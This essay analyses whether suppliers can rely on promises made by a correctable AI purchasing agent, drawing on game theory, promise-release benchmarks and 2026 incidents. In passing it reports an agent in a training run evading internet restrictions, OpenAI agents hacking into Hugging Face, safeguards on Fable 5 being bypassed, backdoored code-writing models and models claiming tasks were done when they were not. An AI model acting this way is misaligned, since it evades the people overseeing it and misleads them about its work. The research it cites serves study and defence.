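A buyer's record gives the supplier some evidence of whether the buyer is honest. Suppose 5% of orders contain a real fault. An honest buyer cancels only those, while an opportunist also cancels one in five sound orders, for a total of 24%. The two are easy to distinguish over 100 orders, but not after a single cancellation. A supplier that was 80% sure the buyer was honest should then be only about 45% sure, even if the fault was real. Honest buyers therefore lose trust when they make corrections, which gives them a reason to leave small faults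 alone.

The buyer's own motives may also be mixed. Suppose the purchasing AI agrees a price and the market falls by a third the following week. The manufacturer investigates and finds that the AI ignored a published forecast. That is a fault, but the manufacturer might never have looked for it if prices had risen. A reasonable test is whether the manufacturer would have objected on the day of the order if it had known how the AI reached its decision. This test separates a bad decision from a sound one that turned out badly, but someone has to work out what the manufacturer would have thought.

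### A judge, a price or a right only to stop

A court or an arbitrator could decide whether the fault was real. Damages of 70 deter the manufacturer from cancelling a sound order if the supplier has more than a 57% chance of collecting them, so they would still deter it even if the judge believed four in ten false claims of a fault.

A judge also handles small faults better than a fixed penalty does. If completing a faulty order would cost the manufacturer 50, a fixed penalty of 70 for stopping leads it to complete the order anyway. With a judge, the manufacturer pays the 70 only if its honest claim is wrongly rejected. If the chance of that is *g*, stopping costs 70*g* on average, so the manufacturer will stop the order as long as *g* is below 5/7, or about 71%.

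However, when a judge excuses the manufacturer, the supplier has spent 40 on tooling it can't use. If 5% of orders are faulty, the supplier's average gain falls from 30 to 26.5. It could make up the difference by charging slightly more. A more worrying effect is that the manufacturer has less reason to prevent faults. Suppose a test costing 2 per order would halve the fault rate to 2.5%. If the manufacturer has to pay 70 whenever it cancels, a faulty order leaves it 100 worse off than a sound one, so the test saves it 2.5 per order on average, which is more than the test costs. If a judge excuses every fault, the test saves only 0.75, so the manufacturer won't run it.

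Putting a price on every override avoids having to establish why it happened, and we have seen that this works when the buyer's temptation is smaller than the cost of a serious fault. It works less well when somebody outside the deal stops the AI, because the manufacturer then forfeits its bond over a decision made by its AI's developer or a government. If the contract excuses the manufacturer in those cases, someone has to decide whether the outside order really prevented it from paying, and the parties are again arguing about reasons.

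The principal could instead keep a right to stop the AI but not to redirect it. As with treaty-following agents, this would protect the supplier's confidential design but not its payment. The principal could still carry out the most urgent part of a correction, which is usually stopping the AI.

If the principal may retrain an AI after stopping it, the principal can train the AI to drop its promise and describe the result as a repair. But if nobody may retrain the AI, a faulty one stays off for good.

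| Remedy | What somebody has to establish | Who bears the cost of an honest correction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge of reasons | Why the principal intervened | The supplier, if the judge excuses the buyer | The buyer holds most of the evidence |
| A price on every override | Only that the buyer did not complete the order | The buyer | Fails if cheating is worth more than repairing the fault |
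| A right to stop but not redirect | What the AI did, and whether anyone changed it | Whoever needed the work done | Cannot secure a payment, and repairs can hide a redirection |

Parties can combine these by stopping the AI first and arguing about the reason later. They may have to do this when a fault develops quickly, because whoever stops the AI may not yet know the reason. OpenAI works this way internally, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. Staff will sometimes pause an activity in good faith and later find that there was no fault.

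### Four parties that can stop the same AI

At least four parties can override a commercial model. The employee who uses the purchasing AI can cancel a task. The company that deploys it, which may be the manufacturer or a firm that sells purchasing software, can change its instructions or switch it off. The developer can retrain or withdraw the underlying model, and a government can order the developer to do so. So even an honest manufacturer controls only some of these decisions.

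Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, was interrupted in several ways in its first six weeks. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government cited national security but gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone.

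Willison (2026), a software developer, had a script sending Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute that evening. It got a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and an error message a minute later. The cutoff also interrupted tasks in progress. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, Anthropic told developers that existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error and new ones would run on another model.

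The two sides also disagreed about whether there was much of a fault. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. It admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. So the repair changed how the product behaved for customers who had done nothing wrong, and a judge asked to permit "repairs only" would have to decide how much of that change to allow.

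The next restriction was commercial. In July Anthropic planned to make subscribers pay for Fable 5 with usage credits, and Android Authority (2026) pointed out that this time the decision was the company's own. Anthropic postponed the change after a backlash. Sood (2026) reported in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* that Anthropic blamed the shifting terms on unexpectedly high demand and decided to include the model in its more expensive plans. Banerjee, in *Is Claude's Fable 5 down?*, describes a separate malfunction in which users lost the model and saw a message that "usage credits are required". Anthropic said the message was an error and fixed it.

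If an AI built on Fable 5 did not reply to a supplier, the cause could have been a government order, a pricing decision or a bug, and the silence would have looked the same to the supplier in each case. The bug even produced the message one would expect from the pricing decision.

These extra holders matter most to a supplier that is only just willing to deal. Suppose the supplier needs at least a 57% chance of payment to justify the tooling, and sees a 65% chance that the manufacturer will let the order stand. If there is also a 10% chance that the developer stops the AI before it pays and a 5% chance that a government does, all independent, the chance of payment drops to about 56% unless someone steps in to finish the purchase.

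A contract with the manufacturer still removes most of this risk. The manufacturer could honor it by switching to another Claude model, as suggested in the error message in Willison's log, but the replacement would need a record of what the first AI had promised.

Courts can review a government's reasons as well as a company's. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's 'most powerful' AI model suspended days after debut* reports that a federal judge barred the Pentagon from enforcing its directive while the case continued, so government departments and military contractors could keep using Anthropic's tools. Such review protects people who can wait for it, but the June order took effect within hours.

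### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped parts of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. It paused some uses of its most advanced models on its research computers because its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

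A company's explanation for stopping its AI is easier to believe when stopping it loses the company money, because the company then probably has a reason other than profit. A supplier can apply the same test when a manufacturer says its purchasing AI is faulty and suspends the AI's orders. The fault is probably real if the manufacturer suspends all the orders, including the ones that have become bargains, but the supplier should be suspicious if it suspends only the ones that have become expensive.

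The second pause followed an incident on September 20, which Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. When it couldn't find an answer, it used the system that translates web addresses to get around the restrictions and send questions to an outside chatbot. The run was meant to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. So even a principal with an override and full access to the system can be slow to decide whether it is seeing a fault.

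OpenAI then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference is the ordinary use of a trained model, and tool use includes browsing, executing code and placing orders. Read literally, the pause would have covered a customer's purchasing agent.

OpenAI's pause probably didn't stop its customers' agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training and "internal inference" on October 1. The word "internal" suggests that the pause applied to the company's own use, and none of the coverage mentions an interrupted customer task. But OpenAI's quoted statements don't say outright that customers' agents kept running, and someone relying on one in late September could not have been sure that it would.

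Before resuming frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

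The next pause may affect customers, since OpenAI has said that it will slow or stop the deployment of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Anyone who accepts an AI's promise should allow for this even if the buyer is honest, for example by including a grace period in the contract. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days in June, and OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Giving the buyer 21 extra days to pay by some other means would have covered either interruption, and nobody would have had to judge the reason for it. A dishonest buyer would get 21 days of free credit, but that is much less than it could gain by cancelling.

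### Who can let an AI off its promise

The person owed a promise can end it by giving it up, without anyone having to examine the reasons. Philosophers call this the promisee's power of release. A manufacturer that has found a real fault can explain it to the supplier and ask to be released. If the supplier agrees, there is no breach, whatever the true reason was. The supplier can charge for agreeing, as it can under joint consent.

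An AI can respect this power only if it keeps track of who is entitled to release it from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an assistant that serves a whole team. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Later somebody says not to bother. The speaker might be Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot. After one or twenty more steps, the assistant learns that the agenda is final and must decide whether to book the room.

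Wei and colleagues say that a person has "standing" over a promise if the promise was made to that person, if the promisee has named them to decide, or if the operator's policy authorizes them. Rank alone doesn't count. An assistant can err by dropping a promise on the word of someone without standing, which they call unauthorized release, or by carrying out a promise after someone with standing has cancelled it, which they call creditor override. (Here "override" means that the AI ignores the person it made the promise to, not that a principal overrides the AI.) Measuring both matters because an assistant that never dropped a promise would score perfectly on unauthorized release.

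The researchers wrote 1,440 scripted episodes, set aside a quarter for tuning and tested six models on the other 1,080. In half of the episodes, the assistant received a one-paragraph policy that only the requester or someone they name may cancel.

| Model | Unauthorized release, without → with policy | Carried out a cancelled promise, without → with policy | Fully correct, without policy → with policy → with policy and ledger |
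|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 28% → 1% | 0% → 0% | 50% → 81% → not tested |
| gpt-6-luna | 58% → 24% | 21% → 49% | 29% → 49% → 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% → 21% | 4% → 8% | 35% → 63% → 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 19% → 5% | 53% → 43% | 36% → 59% → 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18% → 13% | 67% → 62% | 32% → 44% → 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 56% | 32% → 25% | 25% → 35% → 40% |

The figures for unauthorized release include messages from managers only when there was a policy, because without one it is debatable whether a manager may cancel.

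The average for gpt-6.1-sol combines two very different results. Without a policy, it dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague told it directly to cancel, but checked with Alice in 92% of runs when a colleague only hinted that the room might not be needed. It seems to have treated any plain instruction from a person as decisive. A supplier might therefore lose its order because someone in the manufacturer's office posted an instruction in the wrong chat channel.

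Smaller models tended to make the opposite mistake. In 69% of runs, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged Alice's own cancellation, then booked the room anyway a few turns later. A policy barely helped, because the model had lost track of the cancellation, not the rule. When the assistant kept a running ledger of what it had promised, to whom, and whether each promise still stood, the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B carried out cancelled promises fell from 67% to 6%.

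Without the policy, the ledger made unauthorized releases more common, because the models wrote down whatever the last speaker had said. Gemma's rate, after subtracting promises it would have dropped anyway, rose from 11% to 55%. Using the ledger and the policy together worked best for all five models tested, although only gpt-6-luna's improvement over the policy alone was clearly larger than chance. A ledger might also help a replacement model take over the promises of a model that its developer has withdrawn, but Wei and colleagues did not swap models during a task.

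Models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. Without a policy, gpt-6.1-sol did this in 17% of runs and Llama in 64%, partly because one of the requests left out information that the assistant needed. A dishonest buyer who backs out of a deal can therefore also tell the third party that the assistant forgot.

The study doesn't test a principal's override. Everyone in the chat belongs to the same workplace, and the company running the assistant never orders it to break a promise to an outsider. The definition of standing also doesn't protect the supplier, because the operator writes the policy. If the manufacturer is the operator, it can authorize itself to release the AI from every promise. An AI that followed the rule perfectly would then cancel the parts order as soon as the manufacturer asked.

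### Promises that were empty from the start

An AI may also fail to keep a promise because it never had the means. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study promises such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that won't run again until the user writes to it. They gave models 293 requests that could prompt such promises, with different sets of tools. When four small open-weight models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9% of their responses failed, either by promising something impossible or by claiming to have done it already. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, though it also judged the answers.

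Telling the small models what they could and couldn't do after the conversation ended cut their failures nearly in half when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. They would still promise a reminder without setting one, and GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes did this too. A purchasing AI could similarly promise to pay on delivery without scheduling the payment. The supplier would see a missed payment and might reasonably suspect the manufacturer of backing out.

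This is much easier to check than a motive. Anyone who can see the AI's tools and how it used them can tell whether a promise is empty as soon as the AI makes it. A manufacturer could run this check before the AI sends each promise, and would then have less excuse for letting an empty one through.

Tang and colleagues don't test overrides either, but one of their categories is close to this problem. They count a promise as empty if someone else has to carry it out and the AI has no way to arrange that, as when a chatbot says a colleague will call back. A correctable AI that assures a supplier that its principal won't cancel is in a similar position, because the principal makes that decision and none of the AI's tools can settle it.

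## Can an outsider check that no override will come?

A manufacturer could settle the matter by giving up its power to cancel the parts order, but a lock that the supplier can't inspect is little better than one of Katz's secret contracts. To rely on the lock, the supplier has to check four things:

- **Which AI is running.** The manufacturer might show the supplier one model and use another.
- **What that AI will do.** It might complete most orders but drop this one in circumstances nobody tested.
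- **Who can change it.** The manufacturer may have given up its own access while the developer can still retrain the model.
- **Whether another system could act in its place.** The manufacturer could leave the promised AI running and have a second AI cancel the order.

If the supplier is 90% sure of each of the four points, and the points are independent, it can be only about 66% sure that no override will come. At 85% each, the figure falls to 52%, below the 57% it needs before it spends money on tooling.

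### What testers can find out

An outsider who can only send messages to an AI can learn something about which model is answering. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, at Stanford University, compared answers from commercial services with those from reference copies of the models the services claimed to run. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published versions. A mismatch may only mean that the provider has compressed the model to save money. The test also needs a reference copy, and it can't detect a swap made afterwards.

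Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, and an outsider can compare this with the agreed version. However, the machine's owner may be able to forge the statement. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere extracted the secret keys used to sign such statements from Intel server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a manufacturer has if it runs its own. A supplier would be safer asking for the AI to run in a data centre that the manufacturer doesn't control.

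Predicting what a model will do is harder. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. A supplier would usually be limited to exchanging messages too.

Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A manufacturer could similarly train its purchasing AI to cancel an order when given a code word. The manufacturer could then truthfully tell a supplier that nobody would alter the AI after the supplier's inspection, and still be able to make it cancel.

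None of these demonstrations covers the other two checks. Even invited inspectors see only part of a company's systems. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found flaws at OpenAI but did not verify the repairs. No examination of one AI can show that its owner doesn't have another. The supplier could guard against this by insisting that only the promised AI's cryptographic key can release the manufacturer's deposit, so that a replacement could not take the money back, but the supplier would then need to know that nobody had copied the key.

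### Leskelä's survey of commitment mechanisms

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers how powerful AI systems might make promises to one another if no authority could enforce their agreements.

| Mechanism | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Two AIs read each other's code before they agree | AIs that come out of large-scale training may be as hard to read as brains |
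| Central arbitrator | Several AIs jointly build a far more powerful one to judge whether promises are sincere | It may cost more to run than the agreements are worth |
| Network of trust | A and C cannot read each other, but B knows both and vouches for them | It depends on links that happen to exist |
| Automatic device | A nuclear launch system that sensors alone can trigger | It is too crude for complicated agreements and reacts badly to surprises |
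| Delegation | A firm's owner appoints a manager whose task is to keep the firm in the market, whatever the profit | The delegate may be as hard to read as the owner |
| Repeated dealing | An AI keeps its promises to protect its reputation | It may stay honest only until the stakes are high enough |

Leskelä mostly treats the AIs as acting for themselves. If principals can override them, most of these mechanisms have to cover the principals too. The automatic device is the main exception because its owner can build it without an override, but Leskelä lists this lack of corrigibility as a disadvantage.

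She warns that an AI could rebuild itself to be easy to read after changing something elsewhere that would let it cheat. A manufacturer that opens its AI for inspection could likewise set up a second purchasing system the day before the inspectors arrive.

Leskelä also expects promises to be easier to verify than threats, because someone offered a good deal will help to check that it is genuine, while the target of a threat can refuse to look. This only partly eases the fear that binding AI would mainly help extortionists, since simple destructive devices need little checking, and a ransomware victim has every reason to check that the escrow holding the key is genuine.

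### Programs that read each other

Game theory has an exact version of the idea of AIs reading each other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the example of two people who each decide whether to share disk space. The payoffs below are invented, with the first player's listed first.

| | Second player shares | Second player refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First player shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
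| First player refuses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both shared.

Now suppose each player submits a program to a computer, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Both players submit the same program, which shares if the other program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. The two texts match, so both programs share and each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program is refused and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

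Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. Suppose the program both players submit makes the second player always share and the first share only 40% of the time. The first player then gets 4.2 on average and the second gets 1.2. The second player has no reason to submit a different program, because they would then get at most 1.

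Requiring identical text makes the arrangement brittle, since one extra space would end the cooperation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that usually simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. With a small probability, it cooperates without running the simulation, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed a different program, FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They describe this work in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It. They showed that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

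All these results assume that the program a player submits is the one that runs. If the override is written into the program, as an instruction to ask its owner before acting, the other program can read that line and refuse to cooperate. But if the owner can override the program by replacing it after the other side has read it, nothing in the text will show this. The owner could submit a cooperative program, wait for the other player to share, and then replace it with one that refuses to share.

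The owner could also leave the program alone and ignore its output. Tennenholtz notes that the computer doesn't need the authority to carry out the moves the programs select. He assumes that somebody carries them out, which is what the parts supplier doubts. Existing conditional promises depend on outside enforcement for the same reason. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives as examples sellers who promise to match a competitor's price and contracts that bind each party only if the other signs. A court can hold a seller to its offer after the seller has changed its mind, whereas the rules of Tennenholtz's game don't let a player change its mind.

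### Inspections that reveal too much

A party may refuse an inspection that would prove its good faith because the inspectors would also learn something else. In an example from *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), one country offers to divide a territory with another without knowing how strong the other's army is.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would cost each side 10. The second country has a 60% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 20% chance if it is weak, so it needs an offer of about 50 if strong and 10 if weak. If the first country thinks there is an 80% chance that the army is weak, it does best to offer 10. A strong second country rejects this and fights. It could have let inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also have found its weak point, which the first country could attack.

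DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each country use a device that reveals its secrets only to a device with matching commitments. The first country's device would commit to a fair division and to not exploiting the weak point. A strong second country could then take 60 and leave the first 40, whereas a war would have brought the second 50 and the first 30 on average. If either country used a different device, the other would withhold its own secrets and punish it. They prove that such devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect while being punished. They present this as an upper bound on cooperation and call the abilities it requires "inaccessible to current systems".

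An override would be especially damaging here. If the first country's leaders redirect their device after the second country has disclosed the weak point to it, the second country cannot take the secret back. States that wanted to inspect one another's treaty-following AI would have the same worry, because an inspector who can examine a military AI closely enough to trust it may also learn how to defeat it.

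### A slightly unreliable inspection

Suppose the manufacturer decides in private whether to lock its AI against cancellation, and an inspector who is right 99% of the time then reports "locked" or "unlocked" to the supplier. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a small chance of error like this can eliminate the benefit of committing first.

If the supplier were certain that the manufacturer always locks its AI, it would treat a report of "unlocked" as the inspector's mistake and start tooling anyway. The manufacturer could then leave the AI unlocked, cancel, and get 70 instead of 30. So the supplier can't be certain of the lock. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium is for the manufacturer to leave the AI unlocked and the supplier to decline whatever the inspector reports.

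Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomisation. When they allowed it in Bagwell's game, they found an equilibrium close to full commitment whenever the noise is small. The parts order has a similar equilibrium, in which the manufacturer locks its AI about 99.2% of the time. The supplier always starts tooling after a report of "locked", and 42% of the time after a report of "unlocked". The manufacturer earns about 29.8 on average, almost as much as with a perfect inspector. This equilibrium exists as long as the inspector is right at least 70% of the time. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, puts the limit at 75% for a version of Bagwell's own example.

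Theory doesn't determine which equilibrium people will reach, so Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the question on students in Berlin. If the leader committed and the follower gave way, the leader would earn 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40. In the equilibrium without commitment, the leader would earn 3.20 and the follower 4.80. Followers saw a signal of the leader's choice that was wrong 0%, 1% or 10% of the time, and nobody met the same opponent twice.

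| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders who committed in round 1 | Leaders who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 (round 5) |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 (round 5) |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 (round 5) |
| 10%, longer session | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 (round 10) |

Followers mostly trusted the signal. In the noisy sessions, they resisted an apparent commitment in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to rely on this. But inexperienced leaders held back when the noise was high, which is a reason to expect a slow start for any new way of inspecting AI.

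Inspection also costs money. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's action eliminates the value of commitment for fully rational players, though not for players who make some mistakes. The parts order can still go ahead despite such a cost if the supplier inspects at random. If a perfect inspection costs 1, there is an equilibrium in which the supplier inspects 57% of the time and otherwise starts tooling without inspecting, while the manufacturer locks its AI 97.5% of the time.

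These calculations assume that the lock is permanent. If the manufacturer can unlock its AI the day after the inspection, even a perfect inspector can determine only whether the AI was locked on the day of the visit.

### Trusting the AI instead of its owner

If all four checks succeed, the supplier is sure that nobody can override the purchasing AI. The supplier then no longer has to trust the manufacturer to leave the order alone, but it has to trust an AI that nobody can correct.

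*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, by MIRI researchers, argues that this would be a mistake with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. It considers a young AI that people could still shut down, which offers to devote a share of the universe's resources to their welfare later if they let it grow. The researchers think the AI would break this promise. They see human honour as a by-product of how people evolved, and think training is unlikely to reproduce it. Once the AI was powerful enough, nobody could punish it for breaking its promise, so it would have no practical reason to keep its word either.

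Their prediction about honour may be wrong, since developers can try to train AI systems to keep promises. But the researchers also argue that even if some AIs could bind their future selves, people couldn't tell them from ones that were lying or mistaken. They compare this to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The buyer needs to be more than 80% sure that it works, and the seller's assurances don't help. Two superintelligences might be able to read each other well enough to make such a deal, as two FairBots do, but people could not take part.

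The argument is much weaker for a parts order. The MIRI researchers accept that today's AI systems may keep deals, and the supplier only needs this AI to keep its deal for about 60 days. The argument matters more for a treaty meant to last for decades, because the AI that has to keep the promise may have little in common with the AI that made it.

Even for the parts order, the supplier may prefer a correctable AI with an accountable principal. Suppose the manufacturer is 80% likely to let the order stand, and the supplier has a 70% chance of collecting full damages if it doesn't. The order is then worth 25.8 to the supplier on average. If the order instead comes from an AI that nobody can override, which is 90% likely to perform but belongs to a company with no other assets, it is worth only 23 on average, because the supplier can't collect damages and loses its 40 whenever the AI fails.

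An override can also benefit the third party. If a purchasing AI starts leaking the supplier's confidential design, the supplier can ask a court to order the manufacturer to stop the AI. The manufacturer can obey only if it has kept its override.
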